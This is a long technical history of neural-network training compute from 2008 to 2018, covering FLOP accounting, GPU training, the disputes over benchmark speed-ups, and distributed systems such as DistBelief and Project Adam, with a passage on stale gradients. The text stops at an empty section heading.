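# Training compute for neural networks, 2008 to 2018: the hardware and cluster methods behind its growth, and the forecasts built on it

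## What training compute is and why it was scarce before 2008

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning model. Between 2008 and 2018, the largest training runs for neural networks went from a single graphics card to hundreds or thousands of chips running together, and their compute grew far faster than the speed of any one chip. Engineers achieved this by repurposing hardware made for video games, linking machines with faster networks, changing the training procedure so that more processors could share the work, and eventually designing chips for training. Forecasters then extrapolated this growth to predict the size of later training runs and to guess when AI would reach particular abilities.

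Progress in AI also depends on algorithms and data, but those are hard to track. *AI and compute*, a 2018 analysis by the AI company OpenAI, describes compute as "unusually quantifiable". The analysis counts the compute used to train each model. A company with an enormous data centre may still train only small networks if it cannot get more than a few chips to work together on one of them.

### Parameters, passes and updates

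A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its own weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that squashes it to between 0 and 1. A forward pass runs an example through all the layers in order. If the example is an image of a handwritten digit, the network takes in its pixels and outputs ten probabilities, one for each possible digit.

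The backward pass starts from the error, meaning the gap between the network's output and the right answer. It works from the last layer back to the first and calculates, for every parameter, how a small change would alter that error. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient, and it has exactly as many entries as the network has parameters. Training then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that reduces the error:

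new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Averaging the gradient over the whole training set would be accurate, but it would require a pass through all the data for each small step. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient from a small random group of examples, called a mini-batch, updates the parameters, and moves on to the next group. A run repeats this thousands or millions of times. Each update starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so the steps have to happen one after another, which limits how a run can be divided among many processors.

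Almost all the computation in these steps is matrix multiplication. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, show this for one layer with N inputs and M outputs. Each output needs an inner product, which multiplies each of N inputs by its weight and adds the results. If the M lists of weights are the rows of a matrix W, and L examples are the columns of a matrix X, then the single product WX contains all M × L inner products. Computing it takes M × N × L multiplications and about as many additions. The squashing curve is applied only once to each of the M × L results, so it adds very little computation in a layer with a thousand inputs.

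The backward pass adds two more matrix products of the same size, one to compute the gradient of the weights and one to propagate the error to the layer below. OpenAI therefore multiplies the number of operations in a forward pass by 3 to cover both passes. The forward pass uses one multiplication and one addition per weight, so training a fully connected network takes about 6 operations per weight for each example.

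Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, slide a small set of weights across the whole picture. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) showed how to unroll this sliding into an ordinary matrix product in both the forward and the backward direction. So a machine that multiplies large matrices quickly can also train convolutional networks quickly.

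### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, though many writers use "FLOPS" for both. For large runs, OpenAI uses the petaflop/s-day (pfs-day), which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Like the kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time. OpenAI counts each addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of numerical precision, and it counts the operations training used, not the number the hardware could theoretically have performed.

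The gap between those two is large enough to need its own term. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting, for data from memory or for results from other chips. Where OpenAI had no better information it assumed 33% for graphics processors and 17% for ordinary processors, on the basis of its own experience. With utilization in hand, one identity covers every training run:

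**compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

A chip with a peak of 10¹² FLOP/s that runs for ten days (864,000 seconds) at 33% utilization performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0033 pfs-days. A thousand such chips would reach 3.3 pfs-days in the same time at the same utilization, but only 1 pfs-day if coordinating them reduced utilization to 10%. The factors are not independent, and adding chips helps only to the extent that they can be kept busy. Researchers can estimate the unpublished compute of a training run either with this identity or by counting the network's operations directly.

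Growth in compute usually appears as a doubling time. If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year, and small differences in d compound quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× | 5.7× |
| 5.6 months | 4.4× | about 1,700× |
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 205,000× |

The 24-month case is the usual statement of Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Training compute grew at roughly that pace before 2012. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated a doubling time of 5.6 months from 98 models published between 2010 and 2022. The 3.4-month case is OpenAI's figure for the largest runs from 2012 to 2018, which it rounds to a factor of 10 a year. Long extrapolations from such figures deserve some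 suspicion, because a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 3.4 would cut the last entry in the table by more than a quarter, to about 145,000.

### Processors stop getting faster

For most of the history of computing, a researcher who wanted more compute could wait for faster processors. The US National Research Council's report *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimates that individual processors became about 10,000 times faster over the 1980s and 1990s without costing much more or using much more power. It puts the growth in single-processor performance at a factor of about 100 per decade until around 2004 and about 2 per decade after that.

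Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. A chip's power consumption is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its supply voltage. As long as each generation of smaller transistors ran on a lower voltage, designers could raise the clock speed with little increase in power. A 30% voltage cut, for example, halves the power (0.7² ≈ 0.5), which leaves room to double the clock speed. By 2004 the voltage could not go much lower. Any further increase in clock speed then produced more heat, and a mass-market machine can get rid of only a few hundred watts per chip. According to an article in Berkeley Lab's news archive, the industry still expected in 2005 that chips would run well above 20 GHz by 2013, but the chips it sold stayed at around 3 GHz.

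Transistors kept shrinking, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processor cores on each chip. The National Research Council saw no way forward except parallel computing, but it found no good general method of programming parallel machines. Neural networks were hard to train in parallel because each update in stochastic gradient descent depends on the one before. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, pointed out that other learning algorithms split easily across cores, because each core can process its own share of the examples and a central program can combine the results at the end.

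So networks stayed small. Raina and colleagues looked up the sizes of recently published deep belief networks, a type popular at the time that learns from unlabelled examples. They found 1.6 million parameters in a network for images of digits, 2.6 million in one for indexing documents, 3 million in one for text, and 3.8 million in one for images of faces. They wanted to train 100 million. (They warn that these papers may not have used the largest models possible, so the comparison is loose, but it would take a big error to close a gap of 26 to 60 times.)

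In timings by Raina and colleagues, a dual-core 3.16 GHz processor running well-optimized matrix software took about 35 hours per million examples to train a single layer with 45 million weights. They wanted to use tens of millions of examples, which would take weeks for one layer. The training rule for this type of layer takes five matrix products per update, so each example requires about 450 million FLOP, which means the processor sustained about 3.6 billion FLOP/s. At that speed, one pfs-day would take about 760 years.

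Commercial work hit the same limit with much simpler networks. At Microsoft, training a handwriting recognizer took from one week to more than three weeks, depending on the language. Convolutional networks already did very well on small images such as scanned characters, but ordinary processors could not handle training them on large collections of high-resolution photographs (Scherer and Behnke, 2009, *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*).

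### Two ways to divide the work

If one processor will not get faster, the work has to be split among several, and there are two basic ways to do this. In data parallelism, each processor holds a copy of the whole network and works on different examples. In model parallelism, each processor holds a different part of the network, and all of them work on the same examples.

Suppose two processors train a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights, on mini-batches of 100 examples. Under data parallelism, each processor keeps a copy of all the weights and takes 50 examples. Each computes its own gradient, a list of a million numbers. They then exchange gradients, average them and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one processor had handled all 100 examples.

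Under model parallelism, each processor holds the weights for 500 of the outputs and sees all 100 examples. It calculates 500 × 100 = 50,000 output values, which the other processor needs before it can start on the next layer. The backward pass requires a similar exchange of 50,000 error values. Neither processor sends weight gradients, because each updates only the weights it holds.

In this example each processor sends a million numbers per update under data parallelism and about 100,000 under model parallelism. The first figure depends only on the number of weights, but the second grows with the number of examples, and the two are equal at a mini-batch of 1,000. Model parallelism also requires processors to wait and exchange data at every layer, whereas data parallelism needs only one exchange per update. But model parallelism can train a network too large for one processor's memory, which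 plain data parallelism cannot do. Which method is better depends on the shape of the network, the size of the mini-batch and the speed of the connection.

### Graphics cards as a way out

The same division of labour can happen inside one chip if it has enough cores. Graphics processing units (GPUs) had developed many cores because video games have to compute the colours of many pixels at once, each largely independent of the others. They were also cheap. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard noted that a high-end card cost $200 to $500. They wrote that special hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster" because it is expensive, comes with poor software and is obsolete within a few years. Graphics cards, by contrast, already had millions of buyers, and each new generation ran the old programs faster.

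These cards could be programmed only through graphics operations, so early users had to express their calculations as drawing. Oh and Jung stored the weight matrix and the input matrix as textures, the images that games apply to the surfaces of objects. They then had the card draw a rectangle over the whole screen, with a small program setting each pixel's "colour" to the inner product of one row and one column, so that the finished picture was the matrix product. Their network, which looked for text in images, ran about 20 times faster than on an ordinary processor, though it had already been trained. Creating the textures took nearly nine-tenths of the card's time, and arithmetic took very little.

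Training was harder. The program for one pixel could not pass results to its neighbours, so Steinkraus and colleagues had to add up long sums by going over the picture repeatedly, and the forward and backward passes through their two-layer network took about twenty separate pixel programs. One of their two cards calculated with only 24 bits per number. Training adds up many tiny corrections, and this card rounded away so many of them that the trained network made about twice as many errors as it should have. The other card, with 32 bits, matched the accuracy of an ordinary processor. It trained a network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times faster than the processor did, and one with 200 hidden units 1.3 times faster.

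Chellapilla and colleagues ported convolutional networks to the GPU the following year and made them 3.1 to 4.1 times faster. Their unrolling trick and a good matrix library made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on an ordinary processor alone, so the GPU added fairly little beyond careful programming.

GPUs became easier to program for work other than graphics in 2007. On 16 February, NVIDIA (2007), which made many of these cards, released a public test version of CUDA, a set of tools for programming its GPUs in the standard language C. Version 1.0 followed in June with a library of ready-made matrix routines, according to NVIDIA's release notes. *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008) describes the system. Ian Buck, one of its authors, had worked on the 2005 experiments and was by then at NVIDIA. A programmer writes an ordinary C function for a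 single thread of work, and the hardware runs thousands of copies of it. Groups of threads can share a small, fast memory and wait for one another, so a long sum no longer requires drawing the same picture repeatedly.

In its announcement, NVIDIA suggested uses in seismic surveys for oil companies, bioscience and financial modelling. Machine learning researchers were slow to adopt GPUs, which OpenAI describes as uncommon in the field until 2012.

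## Training on a single graphics processor

With CUDA, researchers could program a graphics card without expressing arithmetic as drawing operations, but a program still ran fast only if it suited the way the card stored and moved numbers. Raina and colleagues used an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card from June 2008.

### Threads and memory

The GTX 280 has 240 simple cores, arranged in 30 multiprocessors of 8. The programmer groups threads into blocks, the hardware assigns each block to one multiprocessor, and the multiprocessor runs the block 32 threads at a time. All 32 carry out the same instruction on different numbers, so the chip needs little circuitry for fetching instructions and has more room for arithmetic. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) list the card's peak as 933 billion FLOP/s, compared with 102 billion for a four-core Intel processor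 released 16 months later.

Memory makes that peak hard to reach. The card has 1 GB of global memory, which every thread can use, and each multiprocessor has 16 KB of shared memory, which only the threads of one block can use. Raina and colleagues give speeds of about 100 GB/s for global memory and about 1,000 GB/s for shared memory. Each number takes 4 bytes, so global memory delivers about 25 billion numbers per second, and the cores must perform about 37 operations on each one to reach the peak.

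A simple matrix product, in which each thread computes one inner product directly from global memory, falls far short of this. The thread does one multiplication and one addition for each input and weight it fetches, or one operation per number. If the block first copies a 32 × 32 tile of each matrix into shared memory, it can use each number in 32 inner products, and the ratio rises to 32 operations per number fetched. The two tiles take up 8 KB. Scherer and Behnke similarly kept a moving strip of the image in shared memory for convolutional networks and used each pixel 128 times before replacing it. Arithmetic rather than memory then limited their program.

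Global memory access is also faster when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, because the hardware merges their requests into one (coalesced access). Scattered reads each need a separate transaction. This is a problem in training because the forward pass goes through the weight matrix in one direction and the backward pass in the other, and only one of them can match the order in which the weights are stored. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, addressed this by copying 32 × 32 patches of weights into shared memory, where the order of reading matters much less.

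Even a well-ordered read from global memory takes a while, so the multiprocessor switches to other threads that already have their data. Each multiprocessor can keep 32 groups of 32 threads ready, so the whole card can hold 30,720 threads, or 128 per core. A small network does not provide enough work for that many threads.

### Keeping the parameters on the card

Data moves most slowly between the card and the computer's main memory. In *Where is the Data?* (2011), Gregg and Hazelwood measured this link in four machines at 1.4 to 2.4 GB/s, roughly a fiftieth of the speed of the card's own global memory.

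Raina and colleagues illustrate the problem with the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, which took about 20 milliseconds on their system. They state that arithmetic accounted for only 0.5% of this time and transfers for the rest. That percentage cannot be right, because completing the product's 2 billion operations in 0.1 milliseconds would require 20 trillion FLOP/s, about 20 times the card's peak. At the 364 billion FLOP/s that Lee and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication on the same model of card, the arithmetic takes about 5.5 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices (12 MB) over links like those in Gregg and Hazelwood's machines takes 5 to 9 milliseconds. The transfer therefore takes about as long as the calculation, which agrees with Gregg and Hazelwood's finding that transfers nearly doubled the time for large matrix products on a fast card.

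Raina and colleagues keep all the parameters in the graphics processor's global memory throughout training. The training examples usually do not all fit, so the program copies them over in large chunks. For each update, it picks a mini-batch from the current chunk and keeps all intermediate results on the card.

Their largest single layer has 45 million weights, which take up 180 MB. The GPU took about a third of a second to perform one update on a mini-batch of 192 examples. Sending the weights to the card and back for each update would have added an estimated 0.18 seconds at 2 GB/s.

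The updates happen one after another, but the work within each update runs in parallel. NVIDIA's ready-made library computes the matrix products. For the remaining steps, such as the squashing function, each block of threads handles one example and each thread handles one element of it.

### How much faster the card was

Raina and colleagues timed single layers of four sizes on a million examples each, comparing the graphics card with the dual-core processor in the same machine. The last two columns of the table show their times converted into billions of FLOP/s, again counting five matrix products per update.

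| Inputs × outputs | Weights | Processor | GPU | Speed-up | Processor rate | GPU rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 497 s | 39 s | 12.9× | 12 | 153 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2× | 14 | 228 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 37 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0× | 3.9 | 268 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6× | 3.6 | 261 |

For the largest layer, the GPU cut the time per million examples from 35 hours to 29 minutes. Raina and colleagues attribute the growth in speed-up with layer size to the GPU's greater efficiency on large matrices, which supply enough blocks to keep it busy during waits for memory. The CPU's slowdown contributed more. From the smallest layer to the largest, the GPU's rate rose by a factor of 1.7, while the CPU's fell by a factor of 3.3. If the CPU had sustained its second-layer rate of 14 billion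 FLOP/s, the top speed-up would have been about 19×.

They also trained networks with local connections, in which each group of hidden units sees only one patch of the image. The smaller of the two they timed divides images of 144 × 144 pixels into 256 overlapping patches of 24 × 24 pixels. Each patch has its own 192 hidden units and its own weights, for 28 million weights in all. The GPU trained this network only 9.4 times faster than the CPU did, and the larger one, with 54 million weights, 10.1 times faster.

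The gap between the card and the processor narrows partly because the card has to work through hundreds of products with 576 × 192 weight matrices instead of a few products of large matrices. Each product is too small to use the card's full capacity, so its rate drops to about 83 billion FLOP/s, a third of what it reached on the largest fully connected layer. The processor also runs faster on the small matrices than on the large ones, at about 9 billion FLOP/s, which narrows the gap further.

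Still, the tenfold speedup mattered in practice. Raina and colleagues could stack such layers into a four-layer network with 96 million parameters and train it in around a day, instead of the several weeks a CPU would have needed.

### Weak baselines

Many papers of the time reported speed-ups of 100× or more from GPUs. Lee and colleagues, who worked at Intel, tested such claims by tuning 14 programs for both the GTX 280 and Intel's four-core Core i7-960. On average the GPU was only 2.5 times faster. It was 14.9 times faster on a collision-detection routine from computer games, which could use the card's texture hardware, and slower on two programs, one of them sorting. The programs closest to neural networks were matrix multiplication, where the GPU was 3.9 times faster, and convolution, where it was 2.8 times faster. Lee and colleagues attribute the larger claims mostly to comparisons between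 carefully tuned GPU code and untuned processor code.

Intel had an obvious interest in this result, and NVIDIA answered within days. TechSpot reported that Andy Keane, who ran NVIDIA's GPU computing business, objected that Intel had used a last-generation card. bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010) also noted that the GTX 280 was two years old and the Intel processor less than one. Keane also questioned whether Intel's tuning resembled what real users do, which HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance* considered a fair point. But academics also had doubts about GPU claims. HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010) discussed Intel's study alongside a Georgia Tech paper titled *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*.

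Scherer and Behnke's result illustrates Lee and colleagues' point. They reported that a GTX 285 trained convolutional networks 95 to 115 times faster than a CPU, but their CPU code ran in a single thread and relied on the compiler for optimization. By Lee and colleagues' figures, a program that uses one core of a Core i7-960 and none of its vector instructions (which handle four numbers at once) can reach only a sixteenth of the chip's peak performance. A compiler can recover some of this, so dividing the reported speedup by 16 would overcorrect, but the gap suggests that much of the speedup came from the slow CPU code.

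Raina and colleagues set up their baseline more carefully, using both cores and a fast library, but it also looks slow. In Intel's tests, matrix multiplication reached 94 billion FLOP/s on four cores at 3.2 GHz. At the same efficiency, two cores would reach about 47 billion, making the GPU five to six times faster on the largest layer. This comparison is rough because the processors belong to different generations and mini-batches of 192 examples produce narrow matrices, which are harder to multiply efficiently. For training that consists mostly of matrix products, a speedup of 4 to 20 times is easier to defend than one of 70 or 100.

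Transferring data to and from the GPU does little to reduce its advantage in training, because a run goes through thousands of updates before anyone needs the parameters back. Scherer and Behnke found transfers negligible next to the forward and backward passes, and the timings by Raina and colleagues already include them. For other programs, transfers could shrink the advantage further than Intel's comparison did, since Intel left them out. Gregg and Hazelwood found that including them made typical GPU programs take 2 to 50 times longer than the calculation alone.

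*Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* (2011), by Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao at Google, showed how much of the GPU's speed advantage depends on processing data in batches. They tuned a trained speech recognition network to run on a CPU. Their first version needed 3.89 seconds to process one second of speech. Vector instructions and 8-bit integers reduced this to 0.47 seconds, slightly faster than the 0.49 seconds of a GPU that handled one slice of speech at a time. With 128 slices in a batch, the GPU needed 0.02 seconds, while the CPU got no lower than 0.36 seconds in batches of up to 8.

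Processing examples in batches lets the graphics processor fetch each weight once and use it on many examples. Batches are easy to form in training because all the examples are available from the start, whereas live speech recognition leaves little time to collect them.

### A record with an old algorithm

Cireşan and colleagues, at the Swiss institute IDSIA, trained plain fully connected networks with ordinary back-propagation, updating the weights after every image instead of in batches. They worked on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The previous records on MNIST belonged to fairly elaborate methods. A convolutional network from 2003 had an error rate of 0.40%, and one from 2006, which learned its layers one at a time without labels before the usual training, had an error rate of 0.39%. The best of the IDSIA networks had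 five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights, and it misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%.

A network of this size would normally memorize 60,000 images. To prevent that, they rotated, stretched and warped the whole training set in a new way before each pass through it, so the network hardly ever saw the same image twice. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280 graphics card. They measured the forward and backward passes as 40 times as fast on the card as on the same machine's CPU. At that ratio, the run would have taken more than six months on the CPU alone.

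Updating the weights after every image uses little of the card's computing capacity. Their program adjusted up to 5 billion weights per second, which at 6 operations per weight comes to 30 billion FLOP/s, or about 3% of the card's peak. The limit was memory speed. For each image, the program has to read every weight in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, then read it once more and write the new value. That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 80 GB/s, which is more than half of what the card's memory can deliver. The CPU ran at a fortieth of this speed, so it was moving about 2 GB/s. Lee and colleagues list 32 GB/s for their newer Intel chip, and their two programs that depended purely on memory speed ran only about five times faster on the GPU. Slow CPU code therefore probably explains part of the factor of 40.

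Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected methods that combine both to prevail. The training algorithm was decades old, and earlier researchers had not been able to run it at this scale, which supports the claim. But the network made only four fewer errors on 10,000 digits than the previous record, and chance alone would easily change its count of 35 errors by about six. The large network also relied on image warping, an advance in method from 2003, without which it would have had far too little data.

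*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, the next paper by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), also shows how method could improve accuracy. Averaging the outputs of seven large networks, six of them trained on digits squeezed or stretched to different widths, reduced the error to 0.31%. Seven small networks, each with a single hidden layer of 800 units, had errors of 0.59% to 0.78% individually and 0.43% together. That was not far above the error of the large 2010 network, although the seven had well under half as many weights in total.

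### AlexNet

The annual ImageNet competition was a much harder test than recognising digits of 28 × 28 pixels. It used labelled photographs from the web, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The usual measure is the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label is not among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, a team from the University of Toronto, won with a convolutional network. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how they trained the network, which became known as AlexNet after the paper's first author, Alex Krizhevsky.

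The network has 60 million parameters in five convolutional and three fully connected layers. It was too large for the 3 GB of memory on an NVIDIA GTX 580, because a card has to hold both the parameters and the layer outputs for all 128 images in a mini-batch. The team therefore used model parallelism, splitting the network across two cards in one machine. Each card held half of the units in each layer and could read and write the other's memory without going through the computer's main memory.

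To limit communication, the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. The third convolutional layer and the fully connected layers took input from both cards, while the second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers used only what was already on their own card. This also changed the network itself. Each filter in the fourth layer took input from 192 feature maps instead of 384, so it had half as many weights and needed half as much arithmetic.

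For comparison, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a one-card version with half as many filters in most convolutional layers. The two-card network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower and trained slightly faster.

Training took 90 passes through the images and lasted five to six days, a rate of 200 to 250 images per second. While the graphics cards worked on one mini-batch, the CPU cropped and mirrored photographs for the next, so this extra variety did not lengthen training.

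The choice of activation function also affected training speed. Krizhevsky and colleagues replaced the usual S-shaped curve with a function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In a test on a smaller network, this reached the same training error in a sixth of the updates, a speedup about as large as careful measurements found for GPUs. They reported that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet without this change.

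The competition entry from Krizhevsky and colleagues had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network trained in five to six days had an error of 18.2%, 8 points below the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers. This margin was too large to be due to chance, unlike the margin of four digits on MNIST. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train, and that all their experiments suggested faster GPUs and larger datasets alone would improve the results.

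### Shared code

Few researchers could have written this software themselves. Cireşan and colleagues print several of their GPU routines in full, and much of the code manages memory layout. One array has rows of 33 numbers rather than the 32 it needs, because the extra column keeps threads from colliding when they read shared memory. Such details depend on the card and have little to do with neural networks.

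Libraries gradually relieved researchers of this work. NVIDIA's matrix routines covered fully connected layers from the start. In 2009 Volodymyr Mnih at Toronto wrote CUDAMat, a library for calling GPU matrix operations from Python, and Vanhoucke and colleagues used it for their GPU comparison. Convolution was harder to implement well. Krizhevsky and colleagues published their convolution code as cuda-convnet, which also included all the other operations needed to train a convolutional network. Other groups could then start from the program that produced the ImageNet result and modify the network without changing the GPU code.

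In 2014 NVIDIA released cuDNN, a library of tuned routines for convolution and the other standard steps of the forward and backward passes. Software packages for building networks, such as Caffe, Theano and Torch, could call these routines. Users of the packages described a network layer by layer, while NVIDIA's engineers decided how to divide the work into blocks, threads and tiles and could retune the routines for each new generation of cards.

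## Spreading one network over a cluster

Krizhevsky and colleagues had split AlexNet over two graphics cards because one could not hold it. A network with a billion parameters needs 4 GB for its weights, plus memory for gradients and layer outputs, so training one in 2012 required several machines. Google spread such networks over a thousand ordinary servers and let groups of servers work without waiting for one another. A team from Stanford and NVIDIA used at most 16 servers, filled them with graphics cards and linked them with much faster connections. Andrew Ng, who had worked on the 2009 experiments with single cards, took part in both projects.

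### DistBelief

Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, describe DistBelief, Google's software for training neural networks on clusters of CPUs. They chose CPUs because a graphics card gave little speed-up when a network did not fit in its memory, typically under 6 GB.

DistBelief starts with model parallelism. The user defines what each unit computes and assigns different parts of the network to different machines, and the software handles the messages between them. A machine sends a unit's output to another machine only if that unit connects to one there, and it sends the value once even if many units there need it. This suits networks in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below. If each machine holds the units for one region of the image, only the outputs of units near the region's edges need to be sent to other machines.

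The speedup depended heavily on the type of network. A fully connected speech network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on 8 machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one, and adding more machines slowed it down. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters and local connections ran about 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one, so each machine did only about 15% of the work it could have done alone. Dean and colleagues attributed most of these losses to differences in speed between machines, which left many waiting for the slowest to finish each phase.

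To use more machines than that, DistBelief adds data parallelism. Several copies of the network run at once, each on its own group of machines and its own share of the training data. They share their parameters through a parameter server, a central store divided among many machines. With ten divisions, each one stores and updates a tenth of the parameters. For every mini-batch, a copy fetches the current parameters, computes a gradient and sends it back, and the server applies it immediately. The copies never wait for one another, so a machine that crashes holds up only its own copy, which is an advantage in a run that occupies a thousand machines for days.

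On the speech network, a CPU cluster reached the same accuracy as a single GPU in less than a tenth of the time. The fastest of the main set-ups ran 200 copies of the network, so the result shows how much a large budget could speed up training, not that CPUs were efficient.

### Gradients from old parameters

While one copy computes its gradient, the others keep changing the parameters on the server. The gradient is stale if the server has replaced the parameters it was computed from by the time it arrives. Its staleness is the number of updates the server made between when the copy read the parameters and when its gradient arrived.

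Old gradients can keep training from converging even when there is only one parameter, w. Let the error be w²/2, so that the gradient is w, and let the learning rate be 1. Starting from w = 1, a fresh gradient reaches the minimum at 0 in one step. If every gradient is one update old, w cycles through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and never settles. A smaller learning rate fixes this, but the limit falls quickly as the delay grows. In this example, training converges for learning rates below 2 with fresh gradients, below 1 with a delay of one update, and below about 0.08 with a delay of 20. Training with a smaller learning rate takes more steps, which uses up some of the time saved by not waiting.

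In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016) measured staleness in an 18-layer image network trained on 40 machines. The average gradient was 14.5 updates old in the top layer and 39 in the bottom layer. The bottom layer's gradients are older because each machine reads that layer's parameters first, at the start of the forward pass, and sends its gradient last, at the end of the backward pass.

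They then trained a small network on MNIST digits with artificial delays. Its best test error rose from 0.36% to 0.47% with an average staleness of 20 updates, and to 0.79% with 50. Beyond about 15 updates, training became unstable, and they had to introduce the delay gradually, lower the initial learning rate and sometimes restart from new random weights.

Dean and colleagues knew that their method had little theory behind it, and they used two remedies. One was to train a single copy for a while before starting the others. The other was Adagrad, a rule that gives every parameter its own learning rate:

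learning rate = constant ÷ √(sum of the squares of all past gradients for that parameter)

Parameters with large gradients therefore soon take smaller steps. The two measures together reportedly "virtually eliminated stability concerns". An alternative is to limit staleness by making fast machines wait for slow ones, a method that *Staleness-aware Async-SGD for Distributed Deep Learning* (2015) attributes to work from 2013. Chen and colleagues eliminated staleness by having the machines sum their gradients synchronously, which gave more accurate networks than asynchronous updates did.

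### Faces and cats

DistBelief became famous for an experiment with unlabeled images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network of about a billion parameters on 10 million frames, each taken from a different YouTube video and reduced to 200 × 200 pixels. Most networks at the time had 1 to 10 million connections, according to *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012).

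The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input from the features it extracts. A penalty in the training objective keeps most features inactive on any given image, so each has to represent something fairly specific. The nine layers were arranged in three stacks of three. In each stack, the first layer applied filters to small patches, the second pooled neighbouring results and the third evened out the contrast. The network had separate weights for every position in the image, unlike a convolutional network.

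One copy of the network occupied 169 machines with 16 cores each. Five copies trained at once, with the parameter server split into 256 parts. The run used 1,000 machines for three days.

Le and colleagues then checked whether any single unit responded to faces. Their test set had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated the faces from the rest. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. Choosing the best of many units on the same images used to score them inflates the result, but probably not by much, because the network's best unit before training scored only 67.0%. Other units reached 74.8% on cat faces and 76.7% on human bodies.

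This required images of faces in the training data. When the team removed every frame in which a standard face detector found a face, the best score on faces dropped to 72.5%, slightly below the 74.0% of the best simple filter.

The team also added a classifier on top of the network and trained the combined network on labelled ImageNet photographs in about 20,000 categories, which took 2,000 machines a week. It classified 15.8% of images correctly, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier method. Without the initial training on unlabelled images it still reached 13.6%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from training a big network on labelled data alone.

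### Project Adam

Two years later, Microsoft's *Project Adam* (Chilimbi, Suzue and colleagues, 2014) improved on DistBelief using the same general plan of several network copies, a parameter server and asynchronous updates. It also ran on CPUs. In ten days on 62 machines, it trained a network with 2 billion connections that correctly classified 29.8% of ImageNet images across 22,000 categories. This took 620 machine-days, compared with 14,000 for Google's week on 2,000 machines.

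Chilimbi and colleagues reduced the traffic to the parameter server. In a fully connected layer with M inputs and N outputs, the weight gradient has M × N numbers, but for any one image it is just each of the M inputs multiplied by each of the N error values. The training machines can therefore send those two lists and leave the multiplication to the server. For a layer with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 outputs and a group of 200 images, they send 200 × 6,000 = 1.2 million numbers instead of 9 million. The researchers also divided the network so that each machine's working data fitted in its processor's cache, which is faster than main memory.

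The doubling in accuracy is harder to credit to the system. Project Adam trained a convolutional network similar in design to AlexNet, and a version with 1.1 billion connections, about the size of Google's network, already reached 24%. Most of the jump from 13.6% or 15.8% therefore did not come from size, and the change of architecture is the most likely explanation.

Chilimbi and colleagues suspected that asynchrony had also helped by adding noise that keeps a network from overfitting. On MNIST, their asynchronous system, Adam, scored 99.63% and a single-threaded run 99.39%, a difference of 24 digits in 10,000 in one small network. Chen and colleagues trained a digit network without stale gradients, and it scored 99.64%. The two networks are not strictly comparable, but stale gradients were evidently not needed to reach that accuracy.

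### Graphics cards and a faster network

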